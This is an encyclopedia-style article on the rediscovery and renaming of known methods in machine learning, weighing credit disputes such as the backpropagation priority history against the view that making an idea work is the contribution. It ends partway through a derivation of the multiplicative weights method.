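# Rediscovery and relabeling of known methods in machine learning research

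## What rediscovery and relabeling are, and how machine learning assigns credit

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn patterns from data. It developed alongside statistics, and the two fields have different words for many of the same things. For example, machine learning researchers call a covariate a "feature" and describe estimating a model's parameters as "training its weights." Sometimes a machine learning paper presents as new a method or result that someone had already published, often in another field. This is rediscovery if the authors did not know of the earlier work. Relabeling is giving a known method or concept a new name, knowingly or not.

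The usual source for such word pairs is a one-page glossary by the statistician Robert Tibshirani, which matches "learning" with "fitting" and "generalization" with "test set performance". It is partly a joke, and lists a "large grant" as $1,000,000 in machine learning and $50,000 in statistics. Among later papers, *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) translates the vocabulary for readers trained in econometrics, and *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) does so for specialists in mathematical optimization.

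| Machine learning term | Older term | Where the older term is at home |
|---|---|---|
| training a model | estimating or fitting a model | statistics |
| feature | regressor, covariate, predictor | statistics, econometrics |
| weights | parameters | statistics, optimization |
| classification | discrete response problem | econometrics |
| learning rate | step size | optimization |

Pairs of terms such as "feature" and "covariate" mainly cause confusion, since nobody claims a discovery by using one instead of the other. Confusion also arises when one word has two meanings. A dictionary for data science students by UBC MDS, a master's program at the University of British Columbia, gives "regression" as an example. In machine learning the word means predicting a continuous quantity, such as a price, while in statistics it also covers predicting categories, which machine learning researchers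 call classification. Vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to whether two pieces of work are the same.

### Five practices that are easy to confuse

A new paper can match an old one for several reasons, and they deserve very different amounts of blame.

Unknowing rediscovery is the most innocent kind. In any long text, a few words occur very often and most occur rarely, in a regular pattern now called Zipf's law. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of one family of mathematical models, credit the finding to Estoup, who had found it by 1916. Condon found it again in 1928, and Zipf in 1935.

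Relabeling can happen with or without rediscovery. The economist Herbert Simon proposed a model to explain a pattern in how often words are used. In 1976 Derek Price, a historian of science, used Simon's model to explain why a few scientific papers collect most of the citations, and proposed calling it a "cumulative advantage process". In 1999 Barabási and Albert arrived at the model again while studying networks, and it became "preferential attachment", the name most scientists now use. According to Simkin and Roychowdhury, the model got a new name both times, but only Barabási and Albert rediscovered it.

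In simultaneous discovery, there is no earlier publication to miss. The American sociologist Robert Merton collected many cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) reports that Sigmund Freud credited the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus with independently finding the core of Freud's theory of dreams, that dreams are strange because something in the mind is struggling for expression against resistance. Freud was sure that neither man had known of the other's work.

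Knowing reuse without credit is what most people mean by plagiarism. The surgeon William Halsted complained of it in a letter that Merton quotes. Halsted had shown a colleague in Vienna, Wölfler, how to use cocaine as an anesthetic, after Wölfler had declared it useless in surgery. Before Halsted left the city, Wölfler published an enthusiastic newspaper article on the subject and did not mention him. (This is Halsted's side of the story.)

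Adapting an earlier method and crediting its source is ordinary science. In 1904 Freud wrote that psychoanalysis grew out of his colleague Josef Breuer's "cathartic" treatment, and he listed what he had changed. The treatment had a new name by then, but any reader could see where it came from.

Comparing two papers shows whether they match and whether the later one cites the earlier, but not what the later author had read. The published record is therefore often not enough to distinguish unknowing rediscovery from knowing but uncredited borrowing, and an accusation of plagiarism needs more evidence than a match and a missing citation. Even the author may not know which happened. Psychologists use the word cryptomnesia for a forgotten memory that returns and feels like a new idea. Freud thought this had happened to him, and wrote that careful investigation turned up "hidden and long-forgotten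 sources" behind ideas that had seemed original.

### Degrees of sameness

Prior art is earlier published work that already contains all or part of a claimed contribution. Disputes over rediscovery are often about how much of the contribution the earlier work contains. Four degrees of overlap are worth distinguishing: exact equivalence, special case, shared idea and mere resemblance. Simkin and Roychowdhury's history has good examples of the first three.

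Two methods are exactly equivalent when they produce the same output from the same input after their notation is translated. Simon's model describes how a book is written word by word. With probability α, the next word is new to the book. Otherwise the writer repeats an earlier word, chosen with probability proportional to how often it has already occurred. Decades earlier, the statistician Udny Yule had modeled how biological genera gain species. In his model, each species produces another species in the same genus at rate s, and each genus produces a new genus at rate g.

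To compare the two, Simkin and Roychowdhury first alter one of Yule's assumptions, so that new genera appear in proportion to the number of species instead of the number of genera. Then they translate:

- each occurrence of a word is a species, and each distinct word is a genus;
- s is 1 − α, and g is α;
- time is the logarithm of the book's length.

In both models, the share of genera with n species, or of distinct words with n occurrences, follows a power law for large n, falling off as 1/n^γ. The exponent γ is 2 + g/s in Yule's notation and 1 + 1/(1 − α) in Simon's. Substituting α for g and 1 − α for s turns Yule's expression into Simon's, and the full distributions agree as well.

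But the altered assumption changes which exponents the model can produce. Yule's original model has the exponent 1 + g/s, which can fall below 2, and he needed about 1.5 to fit his data on genera. In Simon's model with a fixed α, the exponent never falls below 2. To recover Yule's original model, Simkin and Roychowdhury have to let α shrink as the book grows, a variant that Simon had also solved. So whether the two models are the same depends on which versions are compared.

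One method is a special case of another when fixing a parameter, or taking it to a limit, turns the second into the first. In 1907 the mathematician Andrei Markov studied an urn that holds one white ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same color, and repeats. If, with probability α, the added ball instead has a color not yet in the urn, the result is Simon's process, with colors standing for words. Setting α to zero gives Markov's urn again, so the urn is a special case of Simon's process, but not the reverse. An author who publishes the general version after the special case has added something, even if everyone needed only the special case.

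A shared idea is a weaker link between two methods, which rest on the same principle but differ in objective, algorithm or working detail. The economist David Champernowne explained the distribution of incomes by sorting people into brackets, each a fixed percentage wider than the one below, and letting them move up or down with fixed probabilities. In the simplest version, people move one bracket at a time and drop more often than they rise. From each bracket to the next, the number of people then shrinks exponentially while income grows exponentially, which produces a power law. Yule's model has the same structure, with the age of a genus in place of the bracket number, because old genera are exponentially rare and exponentially large. But Champernowne's model involves no copying in proportion to present frequency, and no change of notation converts one model into the other. Simkin and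 Roychowdhury call the two models "similar, but not identical".

Mere resemblance is a likeness of name or appearance without a common principle. For example, the word "bias" has two unrelated meanings. In a neural network, a bias is a constant added to a unit's input, which a statistician would call an intercept. The bias of a statistical estimator is the difference between its average value and the true value.

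### Multiples, misnamed laws and missing citations

Sociologists of science studied repeated discovery long before machine learning was a large field. Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples", whether they came at the same time or years apart. By 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled a list of about 150 of them. The standard explanation was that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people pay attention to the problem. Merton noticed that this explanation was itself a multiple, because scientists, historians, Marxists and others had repeatedly proposed it anew for at least a century and a half.

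Merton went further than most, claiming in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a series on a University of Turku blog). This seems hard to test, because once someone has made a discovery, we can't tell whether others would have made it later. A list of 150 multiples also doesn't show how common multiples are, because nobody listed the discoveries that were not multiples. Merton conceded in 1963 that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed.

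Merton's argument about waste holds up better. Funding agencies of the time worried about duplicated research, and Merton agreed that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems. On hard problems, he argued, several independent attempts raise the chance that anyone succeeds. Duplication also helps results get noticed. Many published results went unread until someone found them again, and a result that two or three people announce is more likely to become widely known. Independent discovery is also some evidence that a result is true, although people have independently made the same error. Merton thought there must be a best amount of redundancy, beyond which another attempt adds too little, but admitted that he did not know how to calculate it.

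Merton (1988), in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, explains why scientists care so much about priority, the claim to have published something first. They give their results away, and the only property they keep in them is recognition from their peers. A citation is the smallest unit of that recognition as well as a pointer for readers, so leaving one out deprives the earlier author of some recognition.

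Merton's "Matthew effect" is the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. One of his examples is a pair of genetics papers that Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote together and published back to back. The paper with the better-known Lewontin as senior author collected about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby as senior author collected about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, but the papers' content may explain some of it, since Hubby's paper described the method and Lewontin's described the results.

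Methods are also often named after the people who made them widely known. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed Stigler's law of eponymy, which is that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He credited the idea to Merton so that the law would apply to itself. The law is a joke if read as universal, but examples are easy to find. Georges Lemaître derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble did. Pólya's urn is named after one of the two people who reinvented it in 1923, although Markov had described it earlier.

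In his 1980 note for *This Week's Citation Classic*, Merton described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea, method or finding becomes so widely accepted that people stop citing its source. For example, few physicists who mention general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) counted such omissions on a large scale in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*. Merton did not consider them a breach of the duty to cite, because colleagues in the field know where the idea came from. That defense is weaker when the reader comes from another field, because a computer scientist who encounters an uncited statistical idea has no reference to follow and may not realize that an older literature exists.

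### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning research is published mainly in conference papers, rather than in journal articles as in most sciences. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year and receives more than ten thousand submissions. Authors submit a paper of roughly eight to ten pages, not counting references and appendices, by a fixed deadline. Reviewers, many of whom have their own papers under review, assess several submissions within a few weeks. The conferences ask them to judge originality, among other things. Decisions follow a few months after the deadline, and authors often revise rejected papers and submit them to the next conference.

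Reviewers are not told who wrote a paper, and authors are not told who reviewed it. Reviewers can still learn who wrote it, because most authors also post a preprint, a public version that has not been reviewed, on the server arXiv, many of them before the conference has decided. Researchers commonly use the preprint's date to settle who was first. Other groups may build on the method and cite it before any reviewer has compared it with earlier work. Merton listed premature publication among the side effects of the race to be first, and preprints make early publication very easy.

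Authors usually give a new method a short invented name. "Adam", the name of a procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training, comes from "adaptive moment estimation". "BERT", the name of a language model, stands for "Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers", which hardly anyone uses. The name goes into the title, the results tables and the software, and later authors credit the work by using it. People also search for the method by its new name, and their searches will miss a 1950s statistics article on the same method unless somebody has already made the connection.

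## The view that the field forgets and renames, at a cost

Many statisticians and some machine learning researchers think that the field too often forgets earlier work or renames it, and that this does real harm. They have four main arguments:

- Authors have a duty to find and credit earlier work.
- Researchers who don't know of earlier work waste time on problems that someone has already solved.
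- A new name cuts a method off from the theorems and known failures that people published under the old name.
- Credit flows to well-placed groups instead of to whoever had the idea first.

One can accept some of these arguments and reject others. For example, Merton's point that duplicated work can be useful weakens the argument about wasted time, but someone who usefully duplicates a method should still cite its inventor.

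### The duty to give credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on neural networks since the early 1990s, argued that machine learning should adopt the "honor code" of mathematics. He did so in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015), where he complained that a survey of deep learning by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in *Nature* left out the field's pioneers. Under this code, the inventor of a method gets credit for inventing it, and anyone who popularizes it gets credit only for that. An author whose proof uses a technique similar to somebody else's must make this very clear, and an author who later learns that their result was already known "must at least make it clear later".

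The rule about reinvention covers innocent cases and assigns no blame for missing the earlier work. The obligation starts only when the author learns of that work, so nobody has to establish what the author had read before. Following the rule takes little effort, since an author can post a revised preprint with the missing citation. But it works only if the author agrees that the two methods are the same, and it doesn't specify how hard an author must look for earlier work before publishing.

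Looking for earlier work is difficult, partly because machine learning has few good histories. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, by Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, argues that history helps a field assign credit properly, and surveys more than 40 historical works to see how well they serve that purpose. It finds that popular histories, mostly by practitioners, gave too much space to their authors' own past, and that extensive literature surveys were usually the most reliable guide to credit. The two surveys it calls probably the most prominent are both by Schmidhuber, who is a party to several of the disputes over credit.

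### One filter, four names

The engineer Emil Björnson came across a clear case of duplicated effort as a doctoral student in signal processing. A transmitter with several antennas can aim a signal at one receiver by adjusting what each antenna sends, which engineers call beamforming. It should also keep interference at other receivers low. These aims conflict, so no setting is best for both. Björnson (2019), in *Reproducible Research*, describes a good compromise. Start with the antenna weights that suit the intended receiver best, ignoring everyone else, and then multiply them by a matrix that reduces the power reaching the others. Up to scaling, the result is

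w = (G + λI)⁻¹h

where h describes the channel to the intended receiver, G is a matrix built from the channels to the other receivers, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. If λ is very large, the other receivers hardly matter and w points in the same direction as h.

Björnson found that many authors had independently proposed the same transmit beamforming method over two decades, without citing one another. The earliest paper he found is from 1995. The method has at least four names: the transmit Wiener filter, transmit minimum mean-square error beamforming, virtual signal-to-interference-plus-noise beamforming, and signal-to-leakage-and-noise ratio beamforming. Most of these names describe the quantity that an author wanted to improve, so a search for one can easily miss the others.

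Björnson doesn't attribute this to laziness. Researchers, himself included, choose a problem, browse the last few years of a few journals and conferences for an existing solution, and develop a new algorithm if they find none. More unusual solutions are easier to publish. Yet after decades of research, there is a good chance that someone has already treated a similar problem. Björnson doubts that many beamforming researchers know a 1988 survey of the main results from the 1970s and 1980s. The earlier work may also be in a distant field, since some beamforming problems closely resemble choosing a portfolio of investments. Researchers can't read everything, because the engineering database IEEE Xplore alone held thousands of papers on transmit beamforming. When he wrote, they could search such databases for keywords but not for assumptions or formulas.

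This is one algorithm from a neighboring field, and Björnson didn't estimate how much time anyone lost. Each author probably spent little time deriving the formula again. More time would be wasted afterwards if separate groups tested and extended their own versions without learning from each other. Björnson proposes a shared code library where researchers could find a general algorithm and adapt it instead of writing their own.

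### What a name carries with it

A new name can hide both who invented a method and how it is known to fail. If a statistician proves that a method fails on a certain kind of data, someone who uses the method under another name is unlikely to see the proof and may discover the failure only when a system breaks.

Researchers also cause confusion when they give an old name to something new, the reverse of relabeling. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls such terms overloaded. "Deconvolution" used to mean reversing a convolution, an operation that blends each point of a signal with its neighbors. An early deep learning paper used the word correctly, but later papers applied it to any network with a particular kind of layer that enlarges an image. Readers who see the word in a new paper now have to work out which operation it refers to.

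A borrowed name can suggest properties that a method lacks. A generative model was traditionally a model of the probability distribution of the inputs, p(x), or of inputs and labels together, p(x, y). Many authors now use the term for anything that produces realistic-looking data. This broader use hides that some of these models, including generative adversarial networks, can't by themselves fill in one part of an input given another part.

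The term "covariate shift" has a similar history. It means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. The standard correction, which weights some training examples more than others, relies on that second condition. The influential 2015 paper on batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, described covariate shift as any change in the distribution of a model's inputs. By 2018 that paper was the first result on Google Scholar for "covariate shift", so anyone looking for the statistical theory would first have found a paper that misdefined the term.

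Lipton and Steinhardt also object to suggestive terms, whose everyday meaning implies something that nobody has argued for. Researchers have named techniques "curiosity" and "fear", and parts of models "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior". Once such a term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. A suggestive term can also make a problem look solved. "Reading comprehension", once a grand challenge for AI, became the name for making accurate predictions on particular datasets. A third group is "suitcase words", which pack several meanings together. "Generalization", for instance, can mean success on held-out test data or success in a different population, and "interpretability" has no agreed meaning.

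Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that authors who don't know the earlier terminology are more likely to misuse or redefine it, though they add that experienced researchers do this too. One of their examples is one of Lipton's own papers. They chose examples mostly from their own work and that of established researchers, to avoid singling out students, so the examples aren't evidence of how common the problem is. The complaint wasn't new, since Drew McDermott had criticized suggestive names in AI in 1976, as they note.

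### Whether the language changed

Later studies suggest that researchers increasingly describe their systems in human terms. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) hid words such as "model" and "system" in about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from 2007 to 2023, then used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted the gap better than "it". Human-like descriptions became steadily more common. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) used a simpler version of the measure, the share of computer science abstracts with at least one sentence containing a human-like description. That share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

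This is evidence about only part of the complaint, because the measure scores whole sentences and does not detect overloaded terms or old methods with new names. Some of its scores are also odd. One high-scoring example is the claim that large language models "don't actually think". Some of the increase may have occurred because chatbots do more human-like things than earlier systems did. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves think that human analogies have often been useful, for example in suggesting that a model might do better if it wrote out its reasoning step by step.

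Criticism has not much changed how researchers use the phrase "state of the art" either. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of leading models on ten public benchmarks. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average score had a more than negligible lead compared with the variation between tasks, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would keep its lead whichever fifth of the tasks was removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the higher-scoring model failed at least one of these checks. Oh writes that "claim language remains unchanged" although researchers widely know of the problem. The study is about exaggeration, not renaming, but it suggests that pointing out a bad habit is not enough to end it.

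### The statisticians' complaint

Statisticians often go further and say that much of machine learning is statistics under other names. Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, makes the case at length, blaming the excitement over deep learning for "historical amnesia". One of his examples is the generalized linear model, which John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn introduced in 1972. It predicts an outcome by taking a weighted sum of the inputs and passing it through a fixed function:

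E[Y] = g⁻¹(wᵀx)

Training a single-layer neural network as a classifier in the usual way, by minimizing cross-entropy, gives the same weights as estimating them by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method.

Fokoué's most striking example is attention, the operation at the center of large language models. In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed estimating an unknown value at a point x by averaging the known values yᵢ, giving more weight to those observed at points xᵢ similar to x:

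estimate at x = Σ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K is a measure of similarity. Attention also computes a weighted average. It compares a "query" with a set of "keys", and the more similar a key is to the query, the more weight its "value" gets. If K is the exponential of the scaled product of query and key, the two formulas are identical.

Fokoué's claim of "essential identity" between AI and statistics seems too strong, though he grants that computer science supplied the scalable algorithms and hardware. Nadaraya and Watson averaged fixed observations, while a language model learns how to produce its queries, keys and values, so theorems about how quickly the 1964 estimate approaches the truth as observations accumulate don't automatically apply. A generalized linear model is only a special case of a neural network with many layers, so whoever first trained the deeper network added something.

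The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) makes the same claim in its title, though it acknowledges in a footnote that AI also draws heavily on linear algebra, calculus, numerical optimization and computer science. The society's head of policy, Jonathan Everett (2026), in *Quarterly Policy Blog*, called the paper a "provocative case" intended to start conversations. Flynn (2026), in *how do we highlight the role of statistics in AI?*, gives the practical worry behind the title, which is easier to defend than the title itself, arguing that people who don't see AI as applied statistics are less likely to ask how certain a result is or what to compare it with.

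Faes, Sim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* that medical statisticians call the share of sick patients a test detects its "sensitivity", while machine learning papers call it "recall". Machine learning papers also favor other measures, such as the F1 score and the Dice coefficient, which are the same formula for yes-or-no classification. According to Faes and colleagues, the lack of agreed terms makes it difficult or even impossible to compare studies. Reporting the four underlying counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) would solve much of the problem.

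### Who gets the rewards

The dispute over credit is partly about money and fame. Schmidhuber complains that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton "heavily cite each other" and may have the best public relations machines in the Western world behind them, since Google had hired Hinton and Facebook had hired LeCun. Statisticians make a milder complaint. The blog post *statistics vs machine learning fight* (2008), responding to Tibshirani's joke about grant sizes, says that machine learners "invent annoying new terms, sound cooler, and have all the fun".

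Lipton and Steinhardt describe how a method's name might attract investment. Journalists like descriptions that make algorithms sound human, and one article called a simple type of neural network a "simulated brain". In Lipton's experience, investors are sometimes drawn to startups whose research has been in the news. But Lipton and Steinhardt say they can't tell whether loose language attracted the investors or the investors' interest led to the loose language.

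The evidence for this argument is thin. Schmidhuber is defending his own work as well as other people's, and statistics may get less money for reasons that have nothing to do with names. One possible reason comes from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2025), who writes in *If Statistics Must Die … Let It Go Out with All Its Styles* that many of his colleagues lament that others have reinvented "statistical wheels", but few of them deliver usable solutions as quickly as neighboring fields do. A better test would compare the credit that well-placed and obscure groups receive for similar work, as Merton tried to do with Lewontin and Hubby.

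### What the view predicts

The claim that authors owe credit to earlier work is a moral one, so no experiment could refute it. Evidence could, however, count against the claims about harm.

If relabeling is common, many new methods should turn out to be exactly equivalent to older ones once someone translates the notation. A shared idea is not enough evidence of relabeling, since nearly every method shares an idea with something older. A few famous cases, or one notorious family such as the optimization algorithms named after animals, would not show that relabeling is common, because people remember such cases for being striking.

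If forgetting slows progress, old methods should often match new ones when researchers tune both with equal care. Faes and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found such a match in predicting clinical outcomes, where machine learning was no more accurate than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They also say that machine learning has done best on quite different problems, such as recognizing images and speech, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

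If new names hide known failures, researchers should keep running into problems that the older literature had already described specifically enough for a reader to avoid them.

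## The view that rediscovery is normal and that making an idea work is the contribution

Other researchers regard rediscovery as normal in science and think most of the credit for a method should go to whoever made it work. DeSegur reports in *The Eighty-Year Argument* that LeCun wrote "Ideas are a dime a dozen" in 2026 when Schmidhuber accused him of failing to give credit.

Independent discovery is common outside machine learning. Simkin and Roychowdhury count at least six rediscoveries of the branching process, a model in which each member of a population leaves a random number of descendants. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s. Galton and Watson found it again in the 1870s while studying how family names die out. People working on genes, electron multipliers, polymers and nuclear chain reactions later arrived at their own versions. Like Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiples,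 this count doesn't measure the overall rate of rediscovery. But a chemist studying polymers had little reason to read about surnames, and carelessness is a poor explanation for why so many capable people missed the earlier work.

### How backpropagation works

The leading example in machine learning is backpropagation, which researchers use to train nearly all neural networks. To reduce a network's error, one needs to know how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Backpropagation calculates this for every weight in a single backward pass. The obvious alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, but that takes an extra run for every weight, and even NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 of them.

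The same trick works for any calculation made of simple steps. Take a = 2 and b = 3, and compute:

- c = ab = 6
- d = b + c = 9
- e = cd = 54

To find how strongly e responds to each quantity, start at the end and work backward, adding up the effects through every later step that uses the quantity:

- d has an effect of 6, because e = cd and c is 6.
- c has an effect of 9 directly and 6 × 1 through d, which makes 15.
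- b has an effect of 15 × 2 through c and 6 × 1 through d, which makes 36.
- a has an effect of 15 × 3 through c, which makes 45.

In general, the effect ūⱼ of quantity j on the result is

ūⱼ = Σ ūᵢdᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the quantities i that use j directly, and dᵢⱼ is the derivative of i with respect to j. Mathematicians call this the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. As Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, finding all the effects costs only a small multiple of doing the original calculation once, however many inputs there are.

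In a neural network, the quantities are the inputs and outputs of the units, and the final result is the error E. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, wrote the central step as

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σ (∂E/∂xⱼ)wⱼᵢ

where yᵢ is the output of unit i, xⱼ is the total input to unit j, and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j. This is the same sum, with the weights in place of the derivatives dᵢⱼ. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) accordingly describes backpropagation as essentially equivalent to the reverse mode, applied to a network together with its error function. The 1986 calculation is therefore a special case of a more general method, and the question is who had published that method and what they had done with it.

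### Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, which studied how rounding errors add up in a long computation. A computer rounds almost every intermediate result, and ūᵢ measures how much a small error at step i changes the final answer. The thesis was in Finnish, and Linnainmaa published some of its results in English only in 1976. He didn't promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and Griewank reports that it got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Linnainmaa may not have been first either. According to Griewank, Ostrowski had found the method about five years before Linnainmaa, while modeling chemical processes, but the work wasn't published until 1971.

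Paul Werbos arrived at backpropagation around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard. His account appears in *backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws heavily on published interviews. Werbos was trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. His professors first doubted that the method would work, and later told him it was too trivial for a Harvard thesis. He got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model that forecast nationalism.

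Werbos then had great trouble getting anyone to notice the method. Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition, borrowed a copy of his thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, in 1975 and lost it under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned neural networks. Werbos announced the method in a 1978 article, but page limits kept out the appendix that explained it. His paper applying it to neural networks came out in 1982.

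Historians of backpropagation disagree about how much Werbos's 1974 thesis contained. Schmidhuber says that it lacked Linnainmaa's efficient form, and his chronology, *Who invented backpropagation?*, describes its discussion of neural networks as preliminary. In contrast, *backstory of backpropagation* says that Werbos most deserves to be called the originator. Both accounts put his work before the 1986 paper.

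David Rumelhart, a psychologist, derived backpropagation again in 1982. In a 1985 report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, he, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams wrote that their main theoretical contribution was an efficient way of computing the derivatives, and their main empirical contribution was evidence that local minima don't matter in many learning tasks. (A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, although a better setting exists elsewhere.) Others had already published the theoretical part, so the experiments were the new part.

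The 1986 *Nature* paper describes two of them. In one, a network had to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its center. No single input carries any information about this, so the network needs hidden units, which sit between input and output and whose correct values nobody specifies. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network had solved the problem with only two hidden units. For each hidden unit, the weights on the two sides of the center were equal and opposite, so symmetrical patterns canceled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that only symmetrical patterns canceled out.

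The other network learned who was related to whom in two families, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees. Rumelhart and his coauthors trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about what people had in common. Yet one hidden unit came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

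In 2020, Hinton wrote, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation" (quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, 2020). He claimed credit only for clearly demonstrating that it could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular. This claim is narrower than the one in the 1985 report and easier to defend.

### Why the 1986 paper had such an effect

The experiments showed a way to train hidden layers, which neural network researchers had been seeking for over twenty years. Bernard Widrow, who built some of the earliest trainable networks, said that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for one. But the units in his networks switched abruptly between on and off, so they had no useful derivative, and backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. When Werbos proposed smooth units to Marvin Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky replied,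 as Werbos remembered it, that everybody knew a neuron was either on or off, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise.

Schmidhuber points out that computers had also improved, with those of the 1980s giving about 10,000 times more computing per dollar than those of the 1960s. It is hard to know how much of the paper's effect came from cheaper computing, and this matters for credit because its authors did not make computing cheaper.

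The best support for the tolerant view is that the people who had the formula thought little of it. When Rumelhart first described backpropagation to Hinton, Hinton explained why it wouldn't work. For a meeting in 1983, Rumelhart prepared slides on backpropagation and on another method, and chose to present the other one. Hinton returned to backpropagation only after spending more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines, a kind of network he found more elegant. None of his students would program backpropagation, so he did it himself in a weekend. Terrence Sejnowski, who had also been working on Boltzmann machines, tried backpropagation and found it about ten times faster. A citation to Linnainmaa would have given these researchers only the formula they already had, not evidence that it was worth using.

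### Why matches are easier to see afterwards

Control theorists of the 1950s and 1960s already had a method very close to backpropagation. To steer a rocket efficiently, they worked backward from the end of its trajectory, calculating how the trajectory's cost depended on the rocket's state at each moment. Their equations resemble reverse-mode differentiation in continuous time, and some people now credit backpropagation to a well-known control theory textbook by Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho. Yet Ho was one of the Harvard professors who doubted Werbos, if Werbos's memory is right. If one of the people who knew the older method best didn't recognize the new one, it seems unfair to expect a psychologist in San Diego to find the connection.

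LeCun makes the point about hindsight with a joke, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*. He says he once wrote f(x) = 0 in high school, that every theory is a special case of this, and that he therefore invented everything. Almost any two methods match if they are described vaguely enough, but this is no defense when they match in detail, as Linnainmaa's sum and the 1986 one do.

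### New names and new derivations

Some new names mark a new purpose. People who study rounding error call the quantities ūᵢ "impact factors" because they want to know which errors matter, while control theorists call them "costates". Werbos called his method "dynamic feedback", and David Parker, who found a similar one in 1985, called it "learning-logic". A neural network researcher can tell from the name "backpropagation" what to do with the derivatives, but not from "reverse mode". Frank Rosenblatt had used a version of the name "backpropagation" in 1962 for a different and much cruder way of training hidden layers.

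Names also attract people to a method. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun recalls that researchers rebranded neural networks as deep learning to revive interest in them. The rebranding may have helped the field, but it was promotion, and a reader could reasonably mistake it for a claim of novelty.

Other new names seem to add nothing. Fordyce (2025) complains about "one-hot encoding" in *Machine Learning compared to computational probability and statistics*, a discussion on a forum for operations researchers. The term means turning a category, such as a color, into a row of zeros with a single 1. Operations researchers have long done the same thing when formulating optimization problems. One commenter called such renaming "a sort of planned obsolescence", while another said that the new ideas do add something, which may be true in general.

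Deriving a known result again can be useful. In 1987 Jorge Moré challenged Griewank to find a function whose gradient necessarily takes much more computation than the function itself. Griewank instead rediscovered the reverse mode, which shows that no function with a single output has this property. He later tracked down the earlier discoverers, and the mathematician Nick Trefethen credited him with helping to revive the idea. Merton noted that a second derivation also helps confirm the first.

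### The multiplicative weights method

Backpropagation became famous because one group made it work. By contrast, researchers in several fields found the multiplicative weights method useful, and Arora, Hazan and Kale later combined their versions in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012), which traces the idea through game theory, machine learning and optimization.

Suppose that every day you must follow one of several advisers, without knowing which of them is any good. Give each adviser a weight of 1, and pick one at random with probability proportional to weight. At the end of the day, update every weight:

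wᵢ ← wᵢ(1 + εgᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the payoff of adviser i's advice and ε is a small constant. Say there are three advisers, ε is 0.5, and the payoff is 1 for good advice and 0 for bad. If the first two are right on Monday, the weights become 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and you follow the third adviser on Tuesday with probability 25%. If only the second is right on Tuesday, the weights become 1.5, 2.25 and 1, and you follow the second adviser on Wednesday with probability 47%.

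The proof that this works is short. Let n be the number of advisers and G the number of days on which you can expect to be right. The total weight starts at n, and each day it grows by a factor of 1 + ε times your chance of being right. It therefore ends no higher than n·exp(εG). If the best adviser was right on B days, that adviser's weight alone is (1 + ε) to the power B, which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

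G ≥ (1 − ε/2)B − (ln n)/ε

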